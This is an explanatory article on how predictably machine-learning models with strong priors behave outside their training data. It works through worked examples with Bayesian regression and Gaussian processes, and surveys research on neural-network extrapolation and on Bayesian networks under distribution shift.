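# How predictably few-shot learners with strong priors behave outside their training distribution

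## Priors, few-shot learning and what "predictable" means

Some machine-learning models learn to recognise a new kind of object from a huge stock of labelled pictures. ImageNet-1k, a standard collection, holds 1,281,167 of them in 1,000 categories. Other models carry over what they learned from earlier pictures and need only a handful of new ones. *Frozen Feature Augmentation for Few-Shot Image Classification* (2024) uses a version of ImageNet-1k with five pictures per category, 5,000 in all. In *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021), Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues still reached 84.86% accuracy on ImageNet with only ten pictures per category, compared with their best result of 90.45%.

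Five pictures of herons are not enough to determine what counts as a heron, so a model that learns from them must also rely on assumptions it already has, called a prior. The question is whether a model with a strong prior behaves more or less predictably on unfamiliar inputs than a model that learned the task from a large dataset. A model can be predictable without being accurate, since its errors may be foreseeable.

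### Basic terms

A learner's prior, or inductive bias, is whatever makes it favour one answer over another, apart from the examples it is given for the current task. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses much the same definition for neural networks. A network's design, input encoding, training procedure and initial weights (the starting values of its adjustable numbers) all contribute to its prior. In Bayesian statistics, "prior" more narrowly means the probability a learner gives each possible rule before it sees any examples.

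A learner needs a prior to generalise beyond its examples. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) draws on a 1980 argument by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell: many rules fit any given set of examples but disagree about other cases, so a learner that favours none of them can only repeat its examples. A strong prior heavily favours a few rules, so a handful of examples can pick one out, and it may take a lot of contrary evidence to dislodge that rule. With a weak prior, many rules remain plausible until the data rule them out.

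Few-shot learning means learning a new task from a small number of examples, typically one to a few hundred. *Generalizing from a Few Examples* (Wang and Yao, 2019) defines it as using prior knowledge to generalise to new tasks from a few labelled samples. Researchers usually test it in an "n-way k-shot" format. In a 5-way 1-shot test, the model sees one labelled picture from each of five categories (the support set) and then sorts new pictures into those categories (the query set).

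Much of a modern model's prior comes from pretraining, which is training on broad data before any particular task. Fine-tuning then adapts the model to a task by training it further on examples, which changes its weights. In-context learning leaves the weights alone and puts the examples in the model's input, as when a user shows a chatbot three translated words and asks for a fourth. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, says that fine-tuning typically uses thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples, while in-context learning typically uses 10 to 100. The paper leaves open whether a model learns a new task from its input or recognises one from pretraining. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) leans towards recognition, and describes in-context learning as a way to activate knowledge from pretraining.

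Data are out-of-distribution (OOD) when they come from a different source than the training data. The inputs may change while the task stays the same, as when a classifier trained on photographs is given sketches, or the task itself may be of a new kind. A few-shot learner has two sets of training data, the earlier data that shaped its prior and the few task examples (the support set), so in both cases it matters which set the new data are compared with. For example, a sketch may be unlike the five photographs in the support set but similar to images in the pretraining data.

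*Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* (Liu, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) defines two performance measures often used in this work by comparing models that score equally well on ordinary test data. The model that needed fewer task examples to reach that score has higher sample efficiency, and the model that does better on OOD data has higher effective robustness. Both are measures of accuracy and don't show whether anyone could have predicted the result.

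### Where the data enter

The phrase "learning strong priors from few examples" is ambiguous. It could describe a learner that acquires its assumptions from very little data. Far more often it describes one whose assumptions, acquired from an enormous amount of data, let it learn each new task from few examples. The five-picture models above are the second kind. One of their pretraining datasets, JFT-3B, holds nearly 3 billion images, more than two thousand times as many as ImageNet-1k. GPT-3's few-shot learning also depends, as Brown and colleagues acknowledge, on a broad range of tasks implicit in its pretraining text.

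In *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?*, Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego (2026) measured how much pretraining data improves the accuracy of three few-shot methods on eight image collections. Compared with training on the support set alone, pretraining on other categories from the same collection raised accuracy by 33.4 percentage points on average, and pretraining on a different collection raised it by 23.8. Standard few-shot benchmarks use same-collection pretraining, so they overstate the accuracy of any method meant for a field where such data do not exist.

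The choice of pretraining data, which shapes the prior, also mattered. On Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, the researchers gave every model five examples of each of 20 characters. Accuracy ranged from 45.5% to 72.6% depending on which of seven other collections the model was pretrained on.

A few systems do learn from little data in total. The best-known is Bayesian Program Learning, a cognitive model that treats each handwritten character as a small program for drawing it out of simpler parts. *The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019) compared it with a prototypical network, a neural network trained on many small classification tasks to compare characters. Each had to pick out a new character among 20 after seeing it once. With 30 background alphabets to learn from, the cognitive model had an error rate of 3.3% and the network 13.7%. With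 only five, the cognitive model stayed at about 4% while the network's error rate rose to about 30%. People seldom know more than a few alphabets, and their error rate is at most 4.5%. Lake and colleagues credit the difference between the models to strong built-in assumptions about how people compose and draw characters, and concede that such assumptions are controversial. The assumptions are also specific to this domain, and nobody has hand-built a comparable prior for photographs or for the whole of English.

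So in practice, the two learners being compared have usually both seen a lot of data. They differ in whether most of it arrived before the task and shaped the prior, or arrived as task examples.

### Four kinds of learner

Few-shot learners get their priors in different ways, which affects how much an outsider can know about them. *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (McCoy and Griffiths, 2023) compares several kinds of learner on formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow an abstract rule such as "one or more copies of AB". A Bayesian learner with a hand-written prior learned these languages from few examples, while a standard neural network needed about ten times as many to reach the same level. McCoy and Griffiths then drew invented languages from a hand-written prior and trained an identical network on them by meta-learning,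 which is training on many small tasks so that a new one takes few examples. That network performed nearly as well as the Bayesian learner.

McCoy and Griffiths distinguish this procedure from pretraining. Someone who picks the practice tasks directly controls the prior, whereas in pretraining the prior is a by-product of learning something else, such as predicting the next word.

| Kind of learner | Source of the prior | Data before the task | Task examples needed | Example |
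|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set prior | People write it down | Little or none | Few | Bayesian Program Learning |
| Prior learned from many small tasks | Meta-learning on tasks that researchers choose | Many tasks, real or invented | Few | The meta-trained network of McCoy and Griffiths |
| Prior from broad pretraining | By-product of training on general data | Up to billions of images or words, or more | Few | GPT-3 with examples in its input |
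| Weak prior, large task dataset | Network design and training procedure | None | Thousands to millions | An image classifier trained from scratch on ImageNet-1k |

Real systems combine features of these rows. For example, developers commonly fine-tune a pretrained model on a large task dataset, which makes it hard to tell how much of the original prior remains.

### Three senses of "predictable"

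People who call a model predictable may mean that retraining it would give the same behaviour, that an observer could say beforehand what it will do, or that it gives a warning when it is about to fail. A model can have one of these properties without the others, and all three are distinct from accuracy.

Repeatability means that retraining with another random seed, or another sample of data, yields the same behaviour on new inputs. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, tested it on BERT, a pretrained language model from Google. They fine-tuned 100 copies to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies shared their pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of a small final layer and in the order of the training examples. On ordinary test data, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They were then tested on OOD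 sentence pairs where attention to grammar helps. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, with the subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call the cause underspecification, meaning that several rules fit the training data equally well and arbitrary details of the training run determine which one the model learns. They found signs of it in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health record analysis.

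A model can also be repeatable and wrong. D'Amour and colleagues recount the case of a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn ink marks around the lesions they judged cancerous. Ink is correlated with cancer in such training data, which encourages every retrained copy to learn the same shortcut. The copies should then all tend to classify a harmless mole as cancerous if it has ink around it. An observer who knows about the ink could predict this mistake, though the model's confidence may not indicate it. The BERT copies also shared errors. All 100 gave the wrong label to the same 526 of 9,815 ordinary test sentences, although some of the reference labels were doubtful.

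Statisticians have a standard way to separate consistent from inconsistent error. Leaving aside noise in the data, they write

error = bias² + variance

where bias is the error of the model's average answer and variance is the scatter around that average. "Bias" here means consistent error, and has nothing to do with inductive bias. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use the share of error that comes from variance as a measure of incoherence. At 0 every mistake is consistent, and at 1 every mistake is inconsistent. In the language models they tested, Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini among them, the share rose as the models reasoned for longer. They did not retrain anything, however. They put the same questions to a fixed model many times, with different random draws and sometimes different examples in the input, so their results concern the steadiness of a single model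 and bear on repeatability only by analogy.

A model is forecastable if an observer can say, before testing it, what it will do on new inputs. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems, each with an expected score of 62.5%. One does worse as roads get more winding and another as fog gets thicker, and a simple curve captures each pattern. For two others, success shows no evident pattern across road and weather conditions. A passenger about to set out for the mountains could make an informed decision only about the systems whose failures follow a pattern.

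With signalled failure, the system, rather than an observer, identifies when its answers should not be trusted, through either the model's stated uncertainty or a separate monitor. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes a model's estimate of its own uncertainty from prediction by outsiders, which can take place before the model runs. A model that reliably flagged the cases it was about to get wrong could be safe to use for some purposes, even if it was erratic from one retraining to the next and its developers did not understand it.

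Repeatability does not guarantee forecastability either. A hundred copies of a model may all give the same strange answer that nobody expected. But once the first copy has given it, we can predict the other ninety-nine, so repeatability is useful even in a model that is often wrong.

### Two opposing intuitions

One intuition is that stronger priors make a learner's behaviour more predictable. McCoy and colleagues suggest that their copies of BERT behaved differently from one another because a weak prior does not favour any one of many possible solutions, and that more consistent behaviour may require stronger inductive biases. This is a conjecture, since they did not train a learner with a stronger prior for comparison. Their results do show that a shared pretrained starting point was not enough to make the copies agree. Liu and colleagues test the related hope that a model that sees few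 task examples has less opportunity to learn the quirks of a particular dataset. In one well-known dataset of sentence pairs, for example, the word "cat" is associated with the label "contradiction". A model that never sees the word while training on that dataset cannot learn the false cue from it.

The opposing intuition is that wrong or unseen assumptions produce surprises. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* points out that at least one of the rules that fit a set of examples gets every new case wrong, and that a prior favouring this rule is arguably at least as bad as having no prior. Bencomo and colleagues found a milder version of this. They meta-trained networks to infer remainder functions (such as the remainder after dividing by 7) from noisy examples, using divisors from 1 to 20, and then tested them on divisors from 21 to 40. Even with an example for every whole number from 0 to 99, one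 type of meta-trained network had a mean squared error of about 113 after a single update, compared with about 38 for the same type of network started from random weights and given the same update. Plots from a similar run with fewer examples show the meta-trained network producing curves like those of its old tasks despite clear evidence for a different function.

The source of that failure is obvious because the researchers had chosen the practice tasks, but pretraining can also leave a model with assumptions that nobody chose. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted them accurately, even for solar systems that were not in its training data. When they fine-tuned it on a small dataset of gravitational forces, its predictions followed a nonsensical law that changed with the slice of data.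 An observer who had seen only its orbit predictions might well have guessed that it had learned something like Newton's law of gravity.

People who hold these two views often mean different things by "predictable". A strong prior should help repeatability because it narrows the range of rules that retraining can return, whether or not the favoured rules are correct. Forecastability also requires an observer to know what the prior favours. Observers can read the assumptions of a hand-set prior directly, and they can at least inspect the practice tasks behind a meta-learned one. If the prior comes from broad pretraining, they have to infer it from the model's behaviour, one probe at a time.

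## What a learner predicts where its examples run out

A problem small enough to solve by hand shows how the strength of a prior affects repeatability, accuracy and stated uncertainty. The same problem with a different prior shows why some learners continue a trend beyond their examples while others return to a fixed value. Large neural networks can do either, depending on their design and inputs.

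### A straight line through two examples

Suppose that y is proportional to x, apart from random noise with a variance of 1:

y = wx + noise

A learner estimates the slope w from two examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and predicts y at x = 20. Its prior for w is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean m and variance t. A small t makes the prior strong because it puts nearly all the probability close to m.

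Bayes' rule takes a weighted average of the slope that the prior favours and the slope that the examples suggest. Each weight is a precision, which is one divided by the variance. The prior has a precision of 1/t. The examples on their own suggest a slope of 2, with a precision of 1² + 2² = 5. The learner's estimate, known as the posterior mean, is therefore

w = (10 + m/t) / (5 + 1/t)

With m = 0 and t = 0.1, the prior supplies 10 of the 15 units of precision and pulls the slope down to 0.67, so the prediction at x = 20 is 13.3. If t is 10 instead, the prior supplies only 0.1 of 5.1 units, and the prediction is 39.2.

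If the true slope is 2, the right answer is 40. To measure repeatability, imagine drawing the noise in the two examples again and again and refitting each time. The predictions then scatter with a standard deviation of

20 × √5 / (5 + 1/t)

which is about 3.0 for the strong prior and 8.8 for the weak one. So the learner with the strong prior is almost three times as repeatable, but its average prediction is 26.7 too low. Its mean squared error is 711 (bias²) + 9 (variance) = 720, nearly all of it consistent. The weak prior's is 0.6 + 77 = 77.5, nearly all of it scatter.

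If the prior stays strong but is centred on the truth, with m = 2 and t = 0.1, the average prediction is 40 and the scatter is still 3.0. The formula for the scatter doesn't contain m, so in this problem the strength of the prior controls repeatability whether the prior is right or wrong.

The learner's stated uncertainty doesn't depend on m either. After the examples, the variance of w is 1/(5 + 1/t), so the prediction at x = 20 has a standard deviation of 5.2 under the strong prior and 8.9 under the weak one. A strong prior centred on the wrong value therefore makes the learner's errors confident as well as repeatable. With the strong prior centred on 0, for example, the learner predicts 13.3 ± 5.2 when the answer is 40, an error of five standard deviations.

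Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2022) found in *Pre-Train Your Loss* that an overly strong prior similarly reduces accuracy in a real network. They pretrained an image model on ImageNet, used the result to build a normal prior over the model's weights, and applied that prior to a smaller set of pictures in ten categories. They then multiplied the prior's variance by a range of factors. Small factors, which held the weights close to their pretrained values, hurt accuracy much more than large ones did. They point out that certainty about the best weights for the old task does not imply certainty about the best weights for the new one.

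With enough examples, the choice of m and t hardly affects the prediction. Suppose each learner has 1,000 examples, half at x = 1 with an average y of 2 and half at x = 2 with an average y of 4. The examples then have a precision of 2,500. The learner with the strong prior centred on 0 predicts 39.8, the learner with the weak prior predicts 40.0, and both predictions scatter by only 0.4.

All these learners also assume a straight line, which the examples don't test. Suppose the true curve rises to 4 at x = 2 and then stays flat, so the answer at x = 20 is 4. All the learners are then wrong, and those with 1,000 examples predict about 40 ± 0.4. The learner with two examples and the strong prior centred on 0 comes closest, at 13.3, but only by luck, and another 998 examples would move its prediction to 39.8. More data from the same range can't help, because the straight line and the flattened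 curve have the same values at x = 1 and x = 2.

Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, proved a general version of this. Take two candidate explanations that differ by ε on average (as a root mean square) over the training range, with n examples and noise of standard deviation σ. Any procedure for choosing between them has some probability of choosing correctly when one is true and some probability when the other is. The lower of these two probabilities is at most

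Φ(√n × ε / 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If ε is zero, as it is for the line and the flattened curve, the limit is one half for any n, no better than tossing a coin. If ε is 0.01 and σ is 1, a thousand examples raise the limit to 56%, and a million raise it to almost 100%. The size of the dataset therefore matters when the candidates differ slightly within the training range, and is useless when they coincide there.

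A few examples from just outside the training range can be more useful than many from inside it. At x = 3 the straight line gives 6 and the flattened curve gives 4, a gap of two noise standard deviations. Aguilar and colleagues tested this idea on a sine wave, with four candidate ways of representing the input. In all 300 trials, the candidate that did best on a strip just beyond the training range was the right one. Ordinary cross-validation, which holds out examples from within the range, picked the right one 81.3% of the time.

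### Priors over whole curves

A Gaussian process is a prior over entire curves, so it doesn't have to assume a straight line. A mean and a kernel define it. The mean is the curve's expected height at each point (zero here, for simplicity), and the kernel, k(x, x′), gives the covariance between the heights at x and x′. If the covariance is high, an example at x carries a lot of information about the height at x′.

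The heights at any set of points have a joint normal distribution, so prediction is a matter of conditioning on the heights already observed. With one example (x₁, y₁) and noise variance σ², the prediction at a new point u has

mean = k(u, x₁) × y₁ / (k(x₁, x₁) + σ²)

variance = k(u, u) − k(u, x₁)² / (k(x₁, x₁) + σ²)

For several examples, let c be the column of covariances between u and each example, K the table of covariances among the examples, y the column of observed values and I the identity matrix. Then

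mean = cᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y

variance = k(u, u) − cᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹c

If the prior mean isn't zero, one subtracts it from y first and adds its value at u to the result. The examples influence the prediction at u only through c. Where c is zero, the prediction has the prior's mean and variance, as if the learner had seen no examples.

With a local kernel, c shrinks towards zero as u moves away from the data. The usual choice is

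k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

where s² is the prior variance of the curve and ℓ is the distance over which heights stay related. Take s² = 10, ℓ = 1 and the same two examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4), with a noise variance of 1. The prediction is 3.6 at x = 2, 2.3 at x = 3, 0.5 at x = 4 and 0.04 at x = 5. Meanwhile the stated standard deviation rises from 0.9 at x = 2 to 3.2 at x = 5, which is the prior's own value, √10. At x = 20 the covariance with the nearer example is 10 × e⁻¹⁶², so the examples have no practical effect. For any fixed set of examples there is a distance beyond which this happens, and ℓ sets its scale.

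A linear kernel, k(x, x′) = t × x × x′, gives the same predictions as the earlier regression with m = 0. The covariance between u and an example grows with u, so the data still influence the prediction far from the examples. The prediction follows a straight line, and the stated standard deviation increases in proportion to u.

A periodic kernel relates points that are a whole number of cycles apart:

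k(x, x′) = s² exp(−2 sin²(π(x − x′)/p) / ℓ²)

With a period p of 3, x = 20 is six cycles from x = 2, so the learner makes the same prediction at both points, with the same confidence.

| Prior | Prediction at x = 20 | Stated standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, slope near 0 (m = 0, t = 0.1) | 13.3 | 5.2 |
| Straight line, slope nearly free (m = 0, t = 10) | 39.2 | 8.9 |
| Straight line, slope near 2 (m = 2, t = 0.1) | 40.0 | 5.2 |
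| Local kernel, ℓ = 1 | 0.0 | 3.2 |
| Periodic kernel, p = 3, ℓ = 1 | 3.7 | 1.0 |

All five learners had the same two examples, and anyone with the formulas could have computed each row before running a test. The stated uncertainty in the last column assumes that the kernel is right. It is lowest for the periodic learner, although two examples a third of a cycle apart provide no evidence of a cycle.

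Assumptions of this kind matter just as much in neural networks. Aguilar and colleagues trained a network on a sine wave between −π and π and tested it between π and 3π. When they fed it x directly, its error was 0.3% inside the training range and 155.9% outside. When they fed the same architecture sin x and cos x instead, its error was 0.3% in both ranges. Sin x and cos x repeat every 2π, so values of x outside the training range gave the network inputs like those it had trained on. The two networks had the same error inside the training range, so that error could not have predicted the difference outside it. The examples had no noise and in principle determined the sine wave, but the first network continued the curve incorrectly.

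A partly correct assumption can be worse than none. When Aguilar and colleagues gave a network the right representation of only some of four interacting periodic inputs, its error outside the training range was between 0.50 and 0.60, compared with 0.35 for a network that received only the raw inputs. Even the right representation wasn't always enough. They also trained models on 1,881 planets that orbit close to their stars, then tested how well the models predicted the orbital periods of planets far from their stars. A network with raw inputs was off by 79.0%. Taking logarithms, which turns Kepler's third law into a straight line, reduced the network's error only to 60.9%, whereas a linear fit to the same logarithms was off by 3.8%.

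One of their tests on medical images supports the idea that a good assumption also makes results more repeatable. They trained a network to detect tumours in tissue samples from three hospitals and tested it on samples from another hospital with different staining. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, five training runs averaged 0.754, with a standard deviation of 0.059. Converting all the images to a common stain colour, on the assumption that stain carries no diagnostic information, raised the average to 0.984 and cut the standard deviation to 0.001.

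### Networks that continue in straight lines

Developers who train a network on a large dataset don't usually specify a kernel, but theorists can derive one from the network's design. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) builds on a known result about networks with infinitely wide layers. If such a network trains to convergence, its output, averaged over random starting weights, equals the mean of a Gaussian process without noise. The process's kernel, called the neural tangent kernel, depends only on the architecture and measures how similarly the network's outputs at two inputs respond to small changes in the weights. Real networks have finite width, so the result is an approximation for them, but we can still ask, as before, whether the influence of the examples fades, grows or repeats.

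For one common type it grows. Many networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that a wide two-layer ReLU network becomes linear as its input moves away from the origin in any fixed direction. If v is the direction and r the distance, then for any further step h

f(rv + hv) − f(rv) → βh as r increases

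where the slope β depends on the direction and the training data. The gap between the actual slope and β shrinks in proportion to 1/r. A ReLU network is made of finitely many linear pieces, so it must become linear eventually. What Xu and colleagues added was that this happens close to the training data. When they fitted straight lines to the predictions of trained networks just outside the training range, the lines accounted for more than 99% of the variation in every case, across different depths, widths and learning rates.

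Networks like these fail to extrapolate most curved targets, including the quadratic, cosine and square-root functions tested in the experiments. They can extrapolate a linear target correctly if the training data extend in every direction from the origin. If one input never varies during training, or is always positive, the network may extrapolate the function incorrectly. Xu and colleagues relate this to misleading correlations in real data, where some combinations of features are missing. For example, a picture collection may show camels only in deserts.

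In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) confirmed this behaviour for simple regression networks and extended it to other kinds of unit. They trained small networks on y = x² for x between −3 and 3. Beyond x = 3, a ReLU network continues roughly along the tangent, 6x − 9, so at x = 6 it predicts about 27 when the answer is 36. The predictions of a network of GELU units, a smoother variant of ReLU that is standard in language models, also grew without limit in both directions. At x = 200 it predicted about 1,100, when the answer is 40,000. With sigmoid units, whose output is bounded, the predictions levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

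Those plateaus would have been hard to guess, since the training data stop at y = 9. *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) helps to explain them with a mathematical argument that sigmoid networks settle on constants that depend heavily on the training data. So an observer may know that such a network will level off without knowing at what value.

Rocha and colleagues also measured the effect of adding data. They fitted x² with ReLU networks of fixed size, which can bend in at most twelve places. Going from 5 examples to 150 cut the error inside the training range from 0.399 to 0.052, mostly because the bends were better placed. Even with the extra examples, the network could not curve beyond its last bend.

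Adding a layer norm, a step that rescales the values in a layer to a standard average and spread, can replace this default with bounded predictions. Ziomek and colleagues proved that, for some datasets, the expected output of a wide ReLU network without a layer norm grows without limit. A single layer norm anywhere in the network puts an upper bound on the kernel, and therefore on the expected output, however extreme the input. In experiments with small networks, predictions continued along a line without a layer norm but soon flattened out with one.

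Ziomek and colleagues then trained networks to predict a structural property of proteins with a surface area under 20,000 square ångströms. On similar proteins, networks with a layer norm explained 0.59 to 0.60 of the variation, and networks without one explained 0.58. On larger proteins, the shares were 0.50 with a layer norm and 0.31 without. Ziomek and colleagues acknowledge that bounded predictions are not always better, since a linear trend may really continue. Their guarantee also depends on training, because they showed that some networks with a layer norm fit the training data perfectly and still produce unlimited outputs elsewhere.

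### Networks that fall back on a constant

Image and text classifiers, which take thousands of inputs at once, often behave differently. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) proposed that a network's predictions on unfamiliar inputs drift towards the "optimal constant solution", the answer that would give the lowest average loss on the training data if the model had to give the same answer to every input. This disputed the common view that networks behave erratically on such inputs. For a classifier, the optimal constant solution is the frequency of each label in the training data. For a model that predicts a number and minimises squared error, it is the average of the training values.

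They trained models on eight datasets, including photographs of everyday objects, skin lesions, faces and Amazon reviews. The unfamiliar test data included blurred or noisy versions of the pictures, sketches, and reviews by other users. To measure how unfamiliar each test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. They called the classifier's average confidence on the test set the "OOD score", which runs from 0.5 (indistinguishable) to 1 (perfectly distinguishable). As the score rose, the models' predictions moved closer to the constant. The pattern held for three loss functions and for convolutional networks and transformers, the two main designs for images and text.

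Each layer of the network multiplies its incoming features by a table of weights and adds a fixed number, called a bias, to each result. The weights respond strongly to only a few directions, and features from familiar inputs mostly lie in those directions. Features from unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside them, so multiplying by the weights gives smaller values. This shrinkage accumulates from layer to layer until the biases, which are the same for every input, dominate the output. Kang and colleagues checked this explanation by setting the features at a late layer to zero, and the resulting output closely matched the optimal constant.

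Their mathematical explanation of that match covers a simplified network with a single bias in the last layer. Training sets this bias in proportion to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the examples closest to the boundary between the two classes. The bias therefore approximates the best constant only if those borderline examples have about the same mix of labels as the whole dataset.

Kang and colleagues also reported exceptions. Adversarial images, altered slightly to fool a classifier, moved predictions of handwritten digits further from the constant, although they were more unfamiliar than the originals. Their features grew instead of shrinking. A model that estimates age from photographs of faces moved towards the constant when the faces were blurred, but speckled noise made it predict higher and higher ages, possibly because it treated the rough texture as wrinkles. An unfamiliar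 input can therefore push predictions away from the default if it contains a feature the network responds to strongly.

The measurements also have weaknesses. The OOD score can be high for data that aren't difficult, such as training examples that all share one feature. The comparisons require test sets with similar mixes of labels. For the Amazon reviews, the researchers kept only test reviews that the model had misclassified, which probably already favours hesitant predictions. The results support a common tendency, but Kang and colleagues say they can't yet characterise when, or how far, one can rely on it.

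Where the tendency holds, a designer can use it by choosing a loss function whose best constant is a safe action. Suppose a system gets 1 point for naming the right category out of ten, loses 4 for naming a wrong one and gets 0 for abstaining. A blind guess scores 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 on average, so abstaining is the best constant action. Kang and colleagues trained models to predict these rewards, and the models abstained more often as the pictures became less familiar. Standard classifiers almost never abstained, because their training labels never included abstaining. The two kinds of model did about equally well on familiar data.

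*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) reports a related default in language models. On unfamiliar questions, the models' predictions moved towards the pattern of answers given for the unfamiliar examples in their fine-tuning data. If the answer to those examples was "I don't know", the models defaulted to it. The default came from this part of the training data instead of the overall average.

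Xu described runaway growth and Kang described a drift to a constant, but their settings differ. Xu's theorem concerns a network with unlimited output whose input grows without end. Kang studied inputs with many dimensions, mostly natural or corrupted images, and many of the models were classifiers, whose output probabilities can't exceed 1. Rocha and colleagues accept both findings and restrict runaway growth to regression networks with unlimited outputs and no normalisation layers. Ziomek and colleagues suggest that the number of dimensions might matter because, when it is high, the kernel of a ReLU network is nearly constant over much of the space outside the training data. Normalisation can't fully explain the drift to a constant, since Kang and colleagues also found shrinking features in networks without it.

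More recent studies qualify both results. In *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026), a network trained on the digits 0 to 4 separated those digits clearly in its internal features, while 5 to 9 stayed mixed together. The analysis implies that a network extrapolates badly when an input depends on feature directions that the training data never used, so the raw input's distance from the training data can be a poor guide to how well the network will extrapolate. *Into the danger zone* (2026) points to a growing number of scientific applications in which trained networks generalise much further from their data than pessimistic guarantees imply. It examines which assumptions about the target make stable extrapolation possible, and over what distance.

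Rocha and colleagues warn that a plausible average may not attract attention the way an absurd prediction does. For a model that outputs a single number, the drift towards a constant may therefore make mistakes easier to forecast but harder to notice.

### Bayesian networks under shift

A Bayesian neural network is meant to combine the flexibility of a large network with the explicit prior of a Gaussian process. It places a prior on every weight and averages the predictions of many sets of weights, each in proportion to its probability given the data. The averaged prediction should be less certain where the predictions from different sets of weights disagree.

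Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, found that Bayesian neural networks can do much worse than ordinary ones when test inputs differ from the training data. They sampled the networks' weights with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate method. On a standard set of small pictures, the Bayesian network was more than 5 percentage points more accurate than one with ordinary training, but on heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures it scored 44% against 69%. On handwritten digits with added fog or changed brightness, one Bayesian network did no better than random guessing, while an average of ten ordinary networks remained above 90%.

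The cause is easiest to see in a "dead" pixel, one that is black in every training image. Black has the value zero, so the pixel's weight never affects a prediction during training. The data therefore provide no information about the weight, and its distribution after training is still the prior. If the pixel is not black in a test image, the network multiplies its brightness by effectively random numbers. Ordinary training avoids this because its penalty on large weights drives unused ones to zero.

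A Gaussian process also returns to its prior where it lacks data, and usually does no harm. The difference lies in how the weights enter the prediction. Let p be the brightness of the pixel and v its weight, with a normal prior of mean 0 and standard deviation α. In a linear model the pixel contributes v × p, which averages to zero over the prior, so the mean prediction stays the same and only the stated uncertainty rises. A ReLU unit turns negative values into zero and keeps the positive ones. If nothing else is feeding into it, its average output is

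α × |p| / √(2π) ≈ 0.4 × α × |p|

which grows with the brightness of a pixel that carries no information. Later layers then receive a signal that was absent in training. Izmailov and colleagues proved that the problem extends beyond dead pixels to any fixed linear relationship among the inputs, for example if two measurements always add up to the same total in the training data. Noise breaks such relationships, which is why noisy images did particular damage.

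The same mechanism is a concern for few-shot learning because many combinations of features in a small dataset are constant by accident, and each leaves some weights at their prior. Izmailov and colleagues found that Bayesian networks can do worse than ordinary ones when examples are scarce, even if the test data isn't deliberately shifted. They also designed a prior with little variance in directions where the training inputs barely vary. It improved accuracy on most kinds of shifted data, but Bayesian networks that used it were still less accurate than ordinarily trained ones on images with altered contrast.

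The problem affects some Bayesian methods more than others. In *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026) tested nine approximate Bayesian methods on labelling sleep stages in rodent recordings. They trained on ordinary laboratory mice and tested on five groups that differed in genotype, laboratory or species. The best method raised the average score (macro F1, which runs from 0 to 100) from 76.0 to 82.5 for one architecture and from 77.1 to 79.7 for the other. The most reliable methods combined several independently trained networks.

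This fits the earlier explanation, because each member of such a group has gone through ordinary training, which leaves its unused weights close to zero. Izmailov and colleagues had already noted that averages of this kind hold up well. None of the nine methods was Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, so the sleep study doesn't overturn the 2021 result, but it does show that approximate averaging can help under natural shifts, at least in one field and on fairly small test groups. The uncertainty estimates generally helped detect unfamiliar recordings, but did not consistently help detect cases on which human experts disagreed.

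Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, replace the usual fixed prior with one that depends on both the training inputs and the new inputs. This prior increases the stated uncertainty for inputs far from the training data, much as a local kernel does. They report substantially better uncertainty estimates on real and artificial data.

### Which default an observer can know beforehand

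Learners with strong priors and networks trained on large datasets both revert to default predictions where their examples run out. To forecast this behavior, an observer needs to know what the default is and how far from the data it begins. An observer can derive both for a Gaussian process with a local kernel, because its predictions return to the prior mean over a distance set by the kernel's length scale, ℓ.

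When a large classifier's predictions drift to a constant outside the training distribution, that constant can be computed from the training label counts without running the model. Where the drift begins is much less certain, and an adversarial image or a misleading texture can prevent it altogether. The predictions of a ReLU regression network without normalisation start to follow a straight line almost at the edge of the training data, but the slope depends on the training data and the direction away from it, so it has to be calculated from the trained model. In these respects, a network trained on a large dataset may be easier to forecast than a few-shot learner whose prior nobody has written down.

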